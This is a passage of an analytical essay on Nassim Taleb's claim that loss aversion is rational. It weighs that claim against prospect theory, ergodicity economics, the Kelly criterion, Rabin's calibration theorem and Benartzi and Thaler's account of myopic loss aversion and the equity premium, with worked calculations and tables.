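# Taleb's argument that loss aversion is rational, and the replies to it

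## What Taleb claims, and against whom

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point, usually what a person owns now. For example, many people turn down a coin toss that costs them $100 on tails and pays them $200 on heads, even though they would gain $50 on average. Behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from the textbook model of rational choice, call this refusal a bias. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, replies that such behaviour looks irrational only to someone who studies single bets and ignores the other risks in a person's life. He made the case for general readers in *Skin in the Game* (2018) and for technical readers in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

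The charge of bias starts from the textbook assumption that a rational person cares about final wealth. Someone with $50,000 who takes the toss ends up with $49,900 or $50,200. A dollar matters a little less to people as they grow richer, but the difference is negligible over so narrow a range, so the average gain of $50 should be reason enough to accept. Someone who refuses must be treating the $100 loss as worse than losing a fifth of one per cent of their wealth. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) that the gap between how people respond to losses and to gains is much too wide for differences in wealth to explain. Another complaint is that people are inconsistent, since shoppers respond differently to a $5 surcharge and to the loss of a $5 discount, though either way they leave the shop with the same money.

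Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, in which people value gains and losses rather than final wealth. Its value function turns a change in wealth x into a subjective value v(x):

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

When the exponent α is below 1, each further dollar counts for less than the one before. The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies losses, and a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ from the hypothetical choices of 25 graduate students, though later researchers dispute the size of λ. With those values and equal weights on heads and tails, heads is worth about 106 and tails about −129. The average is roughly −12, so the student refuses. If λ were 1, the average would be about +24 and the student would accept. With λ at 2.25, the prize for heads would have to rise to about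 $251 to make the toss worth taking.

### Loss aversion and risk aversion

Risk aversion, unlike loss aversion, does not require a possible loss. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. For example, they would take $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Neither of those options can lose money, so λ plays no part. Loss aversion also does not always make people cautious. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people tend to gamble when they must choose between a sure loss and a substantial chance of a larger one.

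Taleb often doesn't distinguish loss aversion from risk aversion. In *Skin in the Game* he writes that "risk aversion does not exist" and that what we observe is "a residual of ergodicity". Michael James on Money's *Does Loss Aversion Exist* (2018) reads this passage as an attack on both ideas. Fox Business' *5 Things You Can Learn About Investing* goes further, bringing up loss aversion and then answering it with Taleb's sentence about risk aversion.

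The confusion undermines one of Taleb's examples. He imagines an experimenter who asks how much a subject would pay to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $100, and who reads any overpayment as risk aversion or, "even more foolish", as loss aversion. The fair premium is $1. But the premium is also a loss, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. On the value function alone, with α at 0.88, the subject would pay about 53 cents whatever their λ. Prospect theory explains overpayment for insurance by a separate component, the extra weight people give to small probabilities. To measure λ, an experimenter would need a choice that sets a gain against a loss, as the coin toss does.

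### A hundred gamblers, and one gambler for a hundred days

Taleb explains "a residual of ergodicity" with a thought experiment about a casino, which he gives in section 3.11 of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* and also told to the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb on Rationality, Risk, and Skin in the Game* (2018). A hundred people each gamble an allowance at a casino for a day, and some go bust. If number 27 loses everything, number 28 is unaffected, and an observer can get a good estimate of the casino's edge by adding up what all hundred bring home, counting the bust ones as zero. But if one person gambles there for a hundred days in a row and goes bust on day 27, that person cannot gamble on day 28 or any later day.

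Ruin is a state from which one cannot return to play, such as bankruptcy or death. Taleb also calls it an absorbing barrier. The ensemble average is the average outcome over many people who each take a risk once, while the time average is the average outcome for one person who takes the risk repeatedly. Suppose that a day of gambling carries a 1 per cent chance of going bust. If a hundred people each gamble for one day, about one of them goes bust, which barely lowers the group's average. A person who sets out to gamble for a hundred days has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through them all.

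A quantity is ergodic when its ensemble average and time average are equal. Rolls of a die are ergodic because a hundred people who roll once and one person who rolls a hundred times will both average about 3.5. The gambler's fortune is not ergodic, and by "a residual of ergodicity" Taleb evidently means the mismatch between the two averages. He credits the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann with showing how often economists mistake one average for the other. On EconTalk he added that a lone gambler will eventually go bust even with an edge over the house, unless he cuts his stakes as he loses. The Kelly criterion, the rule of staking the share of wealth that maximises its long-run growth rate, is the best-known way to do that.

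### Three separate claims

Taleb's thesis contains three claims, and any one of them can hold while the others fail.

One of Taleb's arguments is that repeated exposure to a small chance of ruin justifies a caution that a single exposure would not. He makes it in section 3.11 of the 2020 book and in the last chapter of *Skin in the Game*, on the logic of risk-taking. A single motorcycle ride hardly reduces life expectancy, but regular riding does. On EconTalk he used the example of a cigarette. Smoking it makes sense in a one-shot experiment, because the risk is tiny and the pleasure is real, but a grandmother knows that nobody who enjoys one cigarette stops there. He argues that psychologists who study the single episode accuse people of overestimating small risks when those people are responding to the whole run of episodes.

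This claim rests on an unusual standard of rationality. Taleb judges choices by whether they aid survival, whereas economists usually ask whether a person's choices are consistent with one another and serve that person's ends. In *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, a review of *Skin in the Game*, the economist Kling quotes Taleb's definition of the irrational as whatever hinders the survival of a person, a tribe or some larger group. Athenarium's *The intellectual yet idiot* quotes a similar statement by Taleb, "Rationality is risk management, period." The dispute is therefore partly about what "rational" means. Kahneman suggested that evolution favoured creatures that treat threats as more urgent than opportunities. He could grant that loss aversion once kept people alive and still call it a bias in someone who turns down a good bet today.

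The survival standard does not justify every cautious choice. In a talk at Google titled *Skin in the Game*, like his book, Taleb told the audience, "Take all the risks you want, but make sure you're there tomorrow." The traders he admires are paranoid about anything that could bankrupt them and indifferent to ordinary ups and downs. Such a trader, with $50,000 in the bank, would take the coin toss without hesitation. To defend the person who refuses it, Taleb has to connect a $100 loss with ruin.

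Taleb tries to make that connection by claiming that no gamble can be judged apart from the rest of what a person stands to lose. He makes this claim mainly in a passage of *Skin in the Game* that Roberts read aloud on EconTalk. The subject in the insurance experiment may own a car that someone could scratch, or a bakery that could incur a fine. He may have savings in the market and a child at college, and he may fall ill or lose his job. His answer to the experimenter reflects all these risks because, in Taleb's words, "Ruin is indivisible and invariant to the source of randomness that may cause it." Section 3.11 makes the same point with a man who might survive riding a motorcycle, smoking, flying his own propeller plane or joining the mafia, but is almost certain to die early if he does all four.

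Background risk is economists' term for the risks a person already bears when offered a gamble, and narrow framing is their term for judging the gamble without considering those risks. Taleb and the economists agree that a sensible person looks at the whole portfolio. The economists suspect that the subject ignores the rest of the portfolio, while Taleb suspects that the experimenter does. He offers no calculation in the passage, but his argument needs one, because the possibility that a man's car may get scratched does not show how much less a favourable coin toss is worth to him, or whether it is worth less at all.

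Taleb's remaining claim is that when economists find people irrational, they have often left a layer of uncertainty out of their models by treating an unknown number as known. He described the method to Roberts as two tricks. The first is to turn the one-shot problem into a repeated one, and the second is to "perturbate" it, meaning to assume that the model may be wrong in places. He relies mainly on the second trick in "Some Confusions in Behavioral Economics", a short chapter of the 2020 book, where he applies it to two well-known findings.

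The first is Benartzi and Thaler's explanation of the equity premium puzzle, the puzzle of why shares have historically returned so much more than bonds. They attribute it to myopic loss aversion, in which loss-averse investors check their results often and so feel worse about a risky asset than they would if they looked less often. Taleb lets the volatility of shares vary at random, which gives their returns fatter tails. (A distribution has fat tails when rare extreme outcomes dominate the totals.) The other finding is hyperbolic discounting, the habit of discounting the future at a rate that is high for short delays and lower for long ones. In this case, Taleb makes the discount rate itself random.

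That chapter has one paragraph on ergodicity, before the calculations, which do not depend on it. A mistake in the calculations would not affect the claim about ruin. Similarly, a reader persuaded by the casino example has no reason yet to accept what Taleb says about shares or discounting.

### The other biases, and nudging

The defence reaches well past loss aversion. Taleb, in *Opacity*, his online notebook, calls a whole list of supposed errors "extremely rational", provided the observer uses a more realistic probability model or considers the survival of the group as well as the individual. Hyperbolic discounting and myopic loss aversion are on it. So are:

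- intransitive preferences, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A;
- mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to where it came from;
- the 1/n rule, which is to split savings equally among whatever options are on offer;
- "dread risk" fears, the strong fear of rare events that kill many people at once.

Taleb has given reasons for some of these elsewhere. He told EconTalk that anyone who bets repeatedly and wants to survive must bet more freely with winnings, because doing so raises stakes after gains and lowers them after losses. Economists laugh at the habit because the winnings are the gambler's own money and he could walk away with them. Kling quotes Taleb's argument about dread, which compares terrorism with drowning in the bath. Bathtub deaths in the United States will practically never double from one year to the next, whereas deaths from terrorism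 could, so last year's totals are a poor guide to which deserves more fear. Taleb gives no argument for intransitive preferences or the 1/n rule in the notebook entry itself.

The list does not include plain loss aversion, which appears further down the same entry among psychological findings that Taleb expects to hold up because ancient writers already knew them. He finds it in nearly all of Seneca's letters, and traces prospect theory to Livy's remark that men feel the good less intensely than the bad. So in the notebook he accepts that losses hurt more than gains please. In *Skin in the Game* he doubts that anyone has measured the effect properly, and perhaps that anyone could. The two positions are compatible, but they amount to a narrower complaint than "does not exist" suggests.

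Taleb's anger is directed at nudging, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein advocate. Nudging means arranging choices so that people drift towards the option the designer thinks best, while the other options stay open, as in enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Taleb calls it "an invasive and sinister method" in the 2020 book, and in a passage that Athenarium quotes from *Skin in the Game* he attributes much of what Thaler and Sunstein call irrational to their "misunderstanding of probability theory". If people only seem to overrate rare disasters because the psychologist's model leaves out ruin, then a nudge towards more risk pushes them closer to ruin, and the people doing the nudging do not bear the loss. He also argues that humans have managed risk well enough to survive this long, and that a statistician ought to take this as evidence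 of skill.

The worry about misdiagnosis is fair, but it has to be argued separately for each nudge. A default that moves a worker's savings from bonds into shares may expose him to losses he has good reason to fear. But a default that gets him to save at all builds a reserve against ruin, which should count in its favour by Taleb's own standard. The appeal to the record of survival is weaker, because a species can survive with many bad habits if none of them was fatal under the conditions it happened to meet.

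## The argument from ruin and repeated exposure

Taleb's claim about repetition is correct as arithmetic. If each exposure brings ruin with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of ruin within n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the casino gambler who runs a 1 per cent risk each day, that is 63 per cent over 100 days and 99 per cent over 459 days.

Taleb goes further in section 3.11 of the 2020 book, writing that frequent exposure eventually makes ruin certain. That holds only if the risk does not shrink too quickly. A gambler who runs a 1 per cent risk of going bust on the first day, and halves that risk every day afterwards, has less than a 2 per cent chance of ever going bust. How fast the risk accumulates also matters, because people live for a limited time.

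Taleb measures a repeated risk by how much it shortens life expectancy, assuming that the exposure recurs at a certain frequency. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death every day would shorten life expectancy by about three and a half months, while a daily risk of one in ten thousand would shorten it by about 19 years.

Taleb offers the measure as an improvement on psychologists' cost-benefit analyses, but it leaves out the benefits. He accepts crossing the street, which people do all their lives at a small risk of death, so he must think some losses of life expectancy are worth the benefits. That is a cost-benefit judgement, and his rule improves it by counting the risk of the whole habit instead of a single episode. He also writes that firms like Goldman Sachs want zero risk of ruin, not just a small risk, but nobody can meet that standard in everyday life.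 Refusing to accept any risk of ruin in exchange for a benefit is easier to defend when the survival of humanity or an ecosystem is at stake, which Taleb treats as a separate and worse kind of risk.

### A favourable bet that loses money

Repeated bets can hurt even a gambler who never goes bust. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, imagine a fair coin that adds 50 per cent to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails. The average result of a toss is a 5 per cent gain, so the bet looks favourable. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent per toss. If many people start with $100 and each toss 100 times, their average wealth grows to about $13,150, while the typical player is left with 52 cents. Only about one in seven finishes ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average.

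Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a person should choose whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time. This means maximising the average change in wealth when the stakes are fixed sums of money, but the average change in the logarithm of wealth when the stakes are proportions of wealth, as in this example, where it is about −0.05 per toss. They admit that their method is of little use for a one-shot bet, such as a coin toss after which the player dies, but they think such cases are rare.

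John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had published the Kelly criterion in 1956. For a bet that gains b per dollar staked with probability p and otherwise loses a per dollar, the share of wealth to stake is

f = [pb − (1 − p)a] / (ab).

For this toss, the Kelly formula gives a stake of a quarter of the player's wealth. A player who stakes that much each time gains 12.5 per cent on heads and loses 10 per cent on tails, and typically turns $100 into about $186 over 100 tosses. The growth rate falls to zero if the player stakes half their wealth, and is negative above that. The formula also gives a quarter for the toss that wins $200 or loses $100. Someone with $50,000 who followed Kelly would risk $12,500 at those odds, which is 125 times the loss that many people refuse to risk.

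### How much loss aversion this yields

Suppose a person with wealth W can lose L or gain G with equal chances. Under growth maximisation the bet breaks even when (1 + G/W)(1 − L/W) = 1, so the gain they need is

G = L / (1 − L/W).

For someone with $50,000, the formula gives these figures:

| Possible loss | Share of wealth | Gain needed | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2% | $100.20 | 1.002 |
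| $5,000 | 10% | $5,556 | 1.11 |
| $12,500 | 25% | $16,667 | 1.33 |
| $25,000 | 50% | $50,000 | 2.00 |
| $27,778 | 55.6% | $62,500 | 2.25 |

A growth maximiser demands a potential gain of twice the loss only when half of their wealth is at stake, and demands Tversky and Kahneman's ratio of 2.25 only when about 56 per cent is at stake. To risk losing $100, they need a potential gain of $100.20.

Peters and Gell-Mann would not dispute this, since they grant that wealth makes almost no difference to very small gambles. Peters (2019) likewise notes in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics* that a rich person who maximises growth "looks brave", because a given sum is a small proportion of a large fortune. Collins points out in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, a blog post on the research programme that Peters leads, that growth maximisation produces risk aversion but no "kink" at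 the reference point where losses start to count for more. Collins could not think of any behaviour called loss aversion that the theory would reinterpret as growth maximisation.

The economist Matthew Rabin proved a much more general result in 2000. His calibration theorem applies to anyone who cares only about final wealth and for whom each further dollar is worth no more than the one before. If such a person would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

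The $100/$200 toss illustrates the reasoning. Let D be the value a person places on the last $100 they own. If they refuse the toss, the next $200 must be worth less than D to them, and the second half of that $200 must be worth less than half of D. If they would refuse again each time they became $200 richer, the following $200 must be worth less than half of D, the $200 after that less than a quarter, and so on. Any gain, however large, is therefore worth less than 2D. But losing $200 would take away at least 2D, so they should refuse a toss that risks $200 for any prize, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a dislike of small favourable bets cannot come from the value of wealth alone. Rabin's theorem also applies to the growth maximiser, who avoids this conclusion by accepting the toss.

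### Close to ruin

A person can avoid Rabin's conclusion by refusing small bets only when nearly broke. In that case the risk of ruin could support Taleb's argument, and two papers from 2026 calculate by how much.

*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a gambler who stakes a fixed share of wealth in every round and must stop if wealth falls to a threshold. In the main example, the gambler plays 50 rounds at even money with a 55 per cent chance of winning each, so Kelly's formula recommends staking 10 per cent of wealth. The best stake is far lower close to the threshold and rises towards 10 per cent as the gambler gets richer. An economist who did not know about the threshold would mistake the small stakes for a strong dislike of risk, which is the kind of mistake Taleb accuses economists of making.

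The same model also limits his argument. If the gambler cannot reach the threshold before the game ends, the best stake is Kelly's. A single $100 toss can push someone into ruin only if they are already within $100 of it. The prospect of ruin can even encourage risk if ruin isn't too costly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gambler with 105 who will receive 90 if wealth falls to 100 or below. One bad round at a high stake would take wealth to about 82, but the gambler would still get 90, so someone else would bear part of the loss.

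Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, comes closer to deriving loss aversion itself. The player in this model values each dollar equally, discounts future winnings and can never play again after falling to zero. On each turn they can take a sure gain of 1, or a gamble that wins 24 with a probability of 65 per cent and otherwise loses 30. Chen divides the damage a loss does to the player's future prospects by the improvement a win brings. Far from ruin, this ratio settles at about 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25. The unequal payoffs explain only a little of this, since Chen's formula still gives about 2.14 when the win and the loss are the same size.

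Yet the player refuses the gamble only within 30 units of ruin, where a single loss would end the game. Further away, wins and losses both have less and less effect on future prospects. The ratio of the two effects stays near 2.23, but it barely affects the choice, and the player gambles because the average payoff is larger. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological coefficient. In another version of the model, where every option loses money on average, the player gambles when ruin is near because playing safe only delays it. So ruin can justify caution or recklessness, depending on whether the player has a safe way to escape it.

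### A hundred tosses

Repetition also gives a reason to accept the toss. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets.

A hundred tosses bring in $5,000 on average. The bettor loses money overall only if heads comes up 33 times or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 attempts. Even losing all hundred would not ruin someone with $50,000. Samuelson still thought his colleague was inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach, he would refuse the hundredth toss when he came to it. Knowing that, he should treat the ninety-ninth as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the start. He could restore consistency by accepting the single toss.

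Taleb's advice to turn a one-shot problem into a repeated one therefore favours acceptance here. Chances of death accumulate because no later success can cancel a death, whereas a later win can cancel a $100 loss. The risk of ruin depends on how large the stake is compared with the player's wealth. Collins simulated 10,000 gamblers who each started with $100 and tossed a coin 100 times to win $50 or lose $40. He found that 87 per cent finished ahead, but more than half had fallen below zero along the way. If the game had ended at zero, a bet that was favourable on every toss would have ruined most of them.

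### The rest of a person's risks

These calculations leave out the scratched car, the bakery's fine and the other risks that Taleb says a subject has in mind. Suppose the person with $50,000 also has an even chance of gaining or losing $40,000, independently of the coin. For a growth maximiser, this enormous risk raises the gain needed to offset a $100 loss from $100.20 to $100.92, so a toss that loses $100 or wins $200 remains a very good bet.

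Background risk can even make a loss-averse person more willing to accept a gamble. Someone who multiplies losses by 2.25 and otherwise values every dollar equally would refuse the toss if they judged it alone, because it is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5. But if they also have an unrelated even chance of gaining or losing $5,000, and they judge the total, the toss can no longer turn an overall gain into a loss. On average, it adds $50 to a gain or takes $50 off a loss, so its value is now 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 2.25 × 50 = +81.25 and they should accept it.

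In a 2006 paper on narrow framing, Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler looked at refusals of bets such as an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. Even a strong dislike of losses doesn't easily explain these refusals if people combine the bet with their other risks, because the bet then offers diversification. The refusals are much easier to explain if people judge the bet by itself. This account conflicts with Taleb's claim that subjects refuse because they are thinking about all their risks.

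Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proved in 2020 that when one gamble has a higher average than another, adding some independent background noise to both makes the first better at every level of wealth. For the $100/$200 toss, noise with a two-sided exponential distribution and a standard deviation of $300 is enough. Taking the toss then lowers the chance of ending up below any given sum, including whatever sum counts as ruin. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore take it, however much they hate losses, provided they consider the total of the toss and the noise. Normally distributed noise would not be enough because its tails are too thin, so the thick tails that Taleb usually cites as a reason for caution favour the bet in this case.

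His best answer is that real risks are rarely independent. If the person with $50,000 who may gain or lose $40,000 always takes the $100 loss together with the $40,000 loss, the gain they need rises to $909, because the bet takes money away when they are poor and pays when they are rich. Shares often fall when employers are laying people off, and house prices may fall in the same recession. The stakes can also be large, as when a family puts most of its savings into one business. In such cases a person can reasonably demand a gain much bigger than the loss. Economists would agree, for example, that an employee has a good reason to keep savings out of their employer's shares. But these arguments don't justify refusing the laboratory coin toss, which has small stakes and no connection with anyone's job.

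### Does expected utility already cover this?

Peters believes that economics needs new foundations. He criticises expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice. Under this theory, each level of wealth has a number called its utility, and the rational choice is the option with the highest average utility. In the 2019 paper he objects that this average pools the outcomes of imaginary people: "I do not live spread out across a multiverse". Yet he also shows that a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would refuse the +50/−40 per cent bet, as a growth maximiser would, though for a different reason.

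Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, including those of a single decision, and doesn't require anyone to experience the average. They also offer a counterexample to ranking bets by growth. Process A multiplies $10,000 by a thousandth in each of three rounds, leaving less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round, except for a one-in-ten-thousand chance per round of wiping out practically everything. Almost anyone would choose B, which has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending at $10 million. But A has the higher average growth rate because the possible loss in B is so extreme.

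The example works well against growth as a universal rule but less well against growth as a rule for the long run, because over 100,000 rounds of process B the chance of avoiding the wipe-out would be about one in 22,000. Growth rates are a good guide only for someone who will play long enough, and how long that is depends on the bet. People also need to live on their money in the meantime, as Doctor and colleagues point out, and may care more about having enough while raising children than about their final fortune.

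Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximisation with expected-utility theory on the choice between shares and a safe asset. If shares have an expected return μ and volatility σ, and the safe asset returns r, the growth maximiser puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of wealth into shares. An expected-utility maximiser with a standard utility function divides that fraction by γ, a measure of risk aversion, so growth maximisation is the special case where γ is 1. Growth maximisation can involve a lot of risk. If shares return 6 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20 per cent, the growth maximiser borrows to hold shares worth 150 per cent of their wealth. Someone with a γ of 3 would hold 50 per cent.

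The old objection to Kelly was similar. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) recounts that critics mostly accepted his mathematics and mainly resisted the idea that every investor should follow it. Toda also complains that Peters's theory has nothing to offer on a simple problem in which someone earns, spends and invests over three periods of life, which is a serious gap. The charge of pseudoscience is harder to sustain, because Toda bases it on a lack of testable predictions while conceding that the formula for shares is testable.

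Economists disagree about how Peters's programme relates to expected utility theory. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe the programme as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that it is always incompatible with expected utility theory. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) reply that Ford and Kay misunderstand Peters's theory, and deny that it applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains.

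Peters and Adamou (2026) generalise this connection in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. They show that, under certain conditions, maximising expected utility also maximises growth when the utility function matches the way a person's wealth changes over time. Logarithmic utility suits wealth that grows in proportion to itself, and linear utility suits wealth that changes by fixed amounts. Other patterns suit a square-root function, or even one economists would call risk-seeking. Researchers can therefore test the theory by changing how wealth grows and seeing whether people's apparent attitude to risk changes with it, as a gambling experiment in Copenhagen was designed to do.

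Even this wider theory does not produce loss aversion. Peters and Adamou's theorem requires a utility function with a smooth inverse, which rules out a sudden change of slope between gains and losses. Their utility also depends only on wealth, whereas in prospect theory the change of slope occurs at the reference point, which moves whenever a person comes to regard a new level of wealth as normal.

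## The calculations in "Some confusions in behavioral economics"

Taleb's claim about model error rests mainly on this short chapter, where he takes two models, replaces a fixed number in each with a random one, and concludes that the apparent irrationality disappears. The calculation fails for the equity premium puzzle. It explains part of the behaviour in hyperbolic discounting, but not the part that worries economists most.

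### Myopic loss aversion

*Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) tries to explain a gap in returns. From 1926 to 1990, American shares returned about 7 per cent a year after inflation, while Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, returned less than 1 per cent. Shares are riskier, so investors should expect some reward for holding them. But Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott argued in 1985 that the gap was too large for ordinary risk aversion to explain. To account for it, investors would need a risk aversion above 30, on a scale where logarithmic utility is 1. A person with a risk aversion of 30 would accept a guaranteed $51,209 in place of an even chance of having $100,000 or $50,000 to spend, while someone with logarithmic utility would want at least $70,711.

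Benartzi and Thaler start from Samuelson's colleague, who turned down a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100 but would have taken a hundred such tosses. If he counts losses 2.5 times and otherwise values every dollar equally, one toss is worth −25 to him. Two tosses give him a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, which is worth +25. So he should accept two tosses, as long as he doesn't watch them one at a time. Similarly, if share returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, shares lose money in about 46 per cent of months, 38 per cent of years and 17 per cent of decades. A loss-averse investor who checks every month therefore suffers far more often than one who checks every ten years.

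To find out how often investors would have to check their portfolios, Benartzi and Thaler took the monthly returns on American shares, bonds and bills from 1926 to 1990. They drew 10,000 returns for each evaluation period from 1 to 18 months and valued them with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, including the extra weight people give to small probabilities. Shares and the safer assets were equally attractive when investors checked every 9 to 12 months, depending on the comparison. For an investor who checked once a year, the best portfolio was about half shares, close to what many American university staff held in their pension plan.

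A one-year evaluation period is plausible, since people file taxes and read their fullest investment reports annually. But it is one adjustable number fitted to one historical gap, and Benartzi and Thaler concede that they cannot prove the explanation correct. They also checked how much the result depends on the details of prospect theory and found that loss aversion accounts for most of it. With a straight-line value function, a λ of 2.25 and the actual probabilities, the evaluation period fell to 8 months.

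### Taleb's two variances

Taleb writes the value of holding shares for a time t as

H₀(t) = ∫ v(x) φ(x; μt, σ√t) dx,

where v is prospect theory's value function and φ is the normal density with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. He agrees that under this formula, frequent checking makes shares look worse. He then replaces the single variance with two possible ones:

H(t) = ∫ v(x) [p φ(x; μt, σ√(1 + a)√t) + (1 − p) φ(x; μt, σ√(1 − a)√t)] dx.

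The variance becomes 1 + a times its old value with probability p, and 1 − a times its old value otherwise. Taleb describes this as a rare event in which the variance "gets multiplied by a large number", while the overall variance stays the same. He concludes that these "second order effects" cancel the claims about myopic loss aversion.

The formula does not match the description. Its average variance is σ²[1 + a(2p − 1)], which equals σ² only when p is ½. A variance cannot be negative, so a cannot exceed 1 and the variance can at most double. If p were 1 per cent and a were 0.8, the average variance would fall by 78 per cent, and shares would be safer. Taleb uses p = ½ for one of his graphs, which keeps the average variance constant but removes the rare, large jump.

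The conclusion also fails when p is ½. Take a straight-line value function with λ at 2.25. The value of a return X is then

1.625 × mean − 0.625 × E|X|,

where E|X| is the average size of the return, ignoring its sign. With the 6 per cent mean and 20 per cent deviation, the results are:

| Evaluation period | One variance | Two variances (a = 0.8, p = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| One month | −0.021 | −0.018 |
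| One year | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| Two years | +0.041 | +0.051 |

With two variances, the investor still dislikes shares when checking monthly and likes them when checking every two years. The break-even interval between checks, at which shares are worth as much to the investor as an asset with zero return, falls from about 14 months to about 11.5.

Over these periods, Taleb's change makes shares more attractive. If the variance stays the same while some returns become more extreme, the others must lie closer to the average. For yearly returns, the average distance from the mean falls from 16 percentage points to 14.3, and a loss-averse investor with a straight-line value function cares about that distance, not the variance. A mixture that does fit Taleb's description has the same effect. If the variance is ten times larger with a probability of 5 per cent, and a little over half its old value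 the rest of the time, the month is worth −0.016, the year is worth +0.007, and the break-even period is about 10 months.

No choice of tails would remove the effect of checking within Taleb's set-up. He assumes that the average return grows in proportion to t and its spread in proportion to √t. Whether the investor likes shares therefore depends only on the ratio μ√t/σ and on the shape of the distribution. For any given shape, a shorter evaluation period lowers the ratio and makes shares less appealing. It follows that the return investors demand falls with the square root of the evaluation period. This simple rule comes close to the premiums that Benartzi and Thaler found with historical data:

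| Evaluation period | Premium found by Benartzi and Thaler | One variance | Two variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5% | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 years | 4.65% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 5 years | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 20 years | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

So the two variances reduce the premium by about a tenth at every evaluation period.

Taleb's graphs give a different impression because he sets both μ and σ to 1. For shares, the mean return equals the standard deviation only after about 11 years. Losses are rare over that long a period, and fatter tails can add to them. In the straight-line case, the second variance lowers the value at t = 1 from 0.896 to 0.888. The "degradation" that Taleb plots at that point would apply to an investor who is not myopic and looks at their shares about once a decade.

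He also leaves out the extra weight on small probabilities, the part of prospect theory that should be most sensitive to fat tails. Benartzi and Thaler included it. They also used actual monthly returns instead of assuming a normal distribution, so their estimate already included the crash of 1929 and any other extremes in the record.

### Is the premium real?

Taleb's better objections don't depend on the algebra. He writes that the "true problem" is thick tails, which make averages converge slowly. Even if returns were normally distributed, 65 years of data with a standard deviation of 20 per cent would leave a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a measured premium of 6.5 per cent is compatible with a true premium anywhere from 1.6 to 11.4 per cent. Thick tails increase this uncertainty, because the crash that matters most may not have happened yet.

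The longer record gives him some support. Benartzi and Thaler cite Jeremy Siegel's figures, in which shares returned 5.7 per cent a year after inflation from 1802 to 1870, 6.6 per cent from 1871 to 1925 and 6.4 per cent from 1926 to 1990. Government bonds returned 5.1, 3.1 and 0.5 per cent over the same periods. The return on shares changed little, but the premium over bonds rose from 0.6 points in the first period to 5.9 in the last. If the true premium is 3 per cent, investors behave as though they check their investments every five years, and there is much less myopia to explain.

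Rietz proposed in 1988 that the premium might be fair compensation for the risk of a catastrophe. Benartzi and Thaler answer that the catastrophe would have to be much worse than the 1929 crash and hurt shares but not bonds, whereas hyperinflation, for example, would presumably hurt bonds more. That is a reasonable demand, and Taleb does not meet it. His objection casts doubt on the size of the puzzle but does not show that myopic loss aversion is the wrong explanation for whatever premium exists.

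Taleb also objects that individual investors, who have only one life, do not earn the market's average return. Volatility does slow the growth of a single investor's wealth. With a mean return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the long-run growth rate is only about 4 per cent. But this makes the equity premium puzzle harder, because an investor who maximises growth, with a risk aversion of 1, would borrow to buy more shares at these returns. Mehra and Prescott complained that investors act as if their risk aversion were above 30.

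Evidence on individual savers also favours shares. MaCurdy and Shoven, whose 1992 study Benartzi and Thaler describe, worked out what would have happened to university staff who invested a tenth of their salary every year. Over 40-year careers, those who bought only bonds never finished ahead of those who bought only shares. Over 25 years bonds occasionally won, though never by more than 20 per cent. These results are for one saver over time, which is the comparison Taleb asks for. But they come from one very successful market, and from imaginary savers who never had to sell in a slump after losing their jobs.

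### One massage or two

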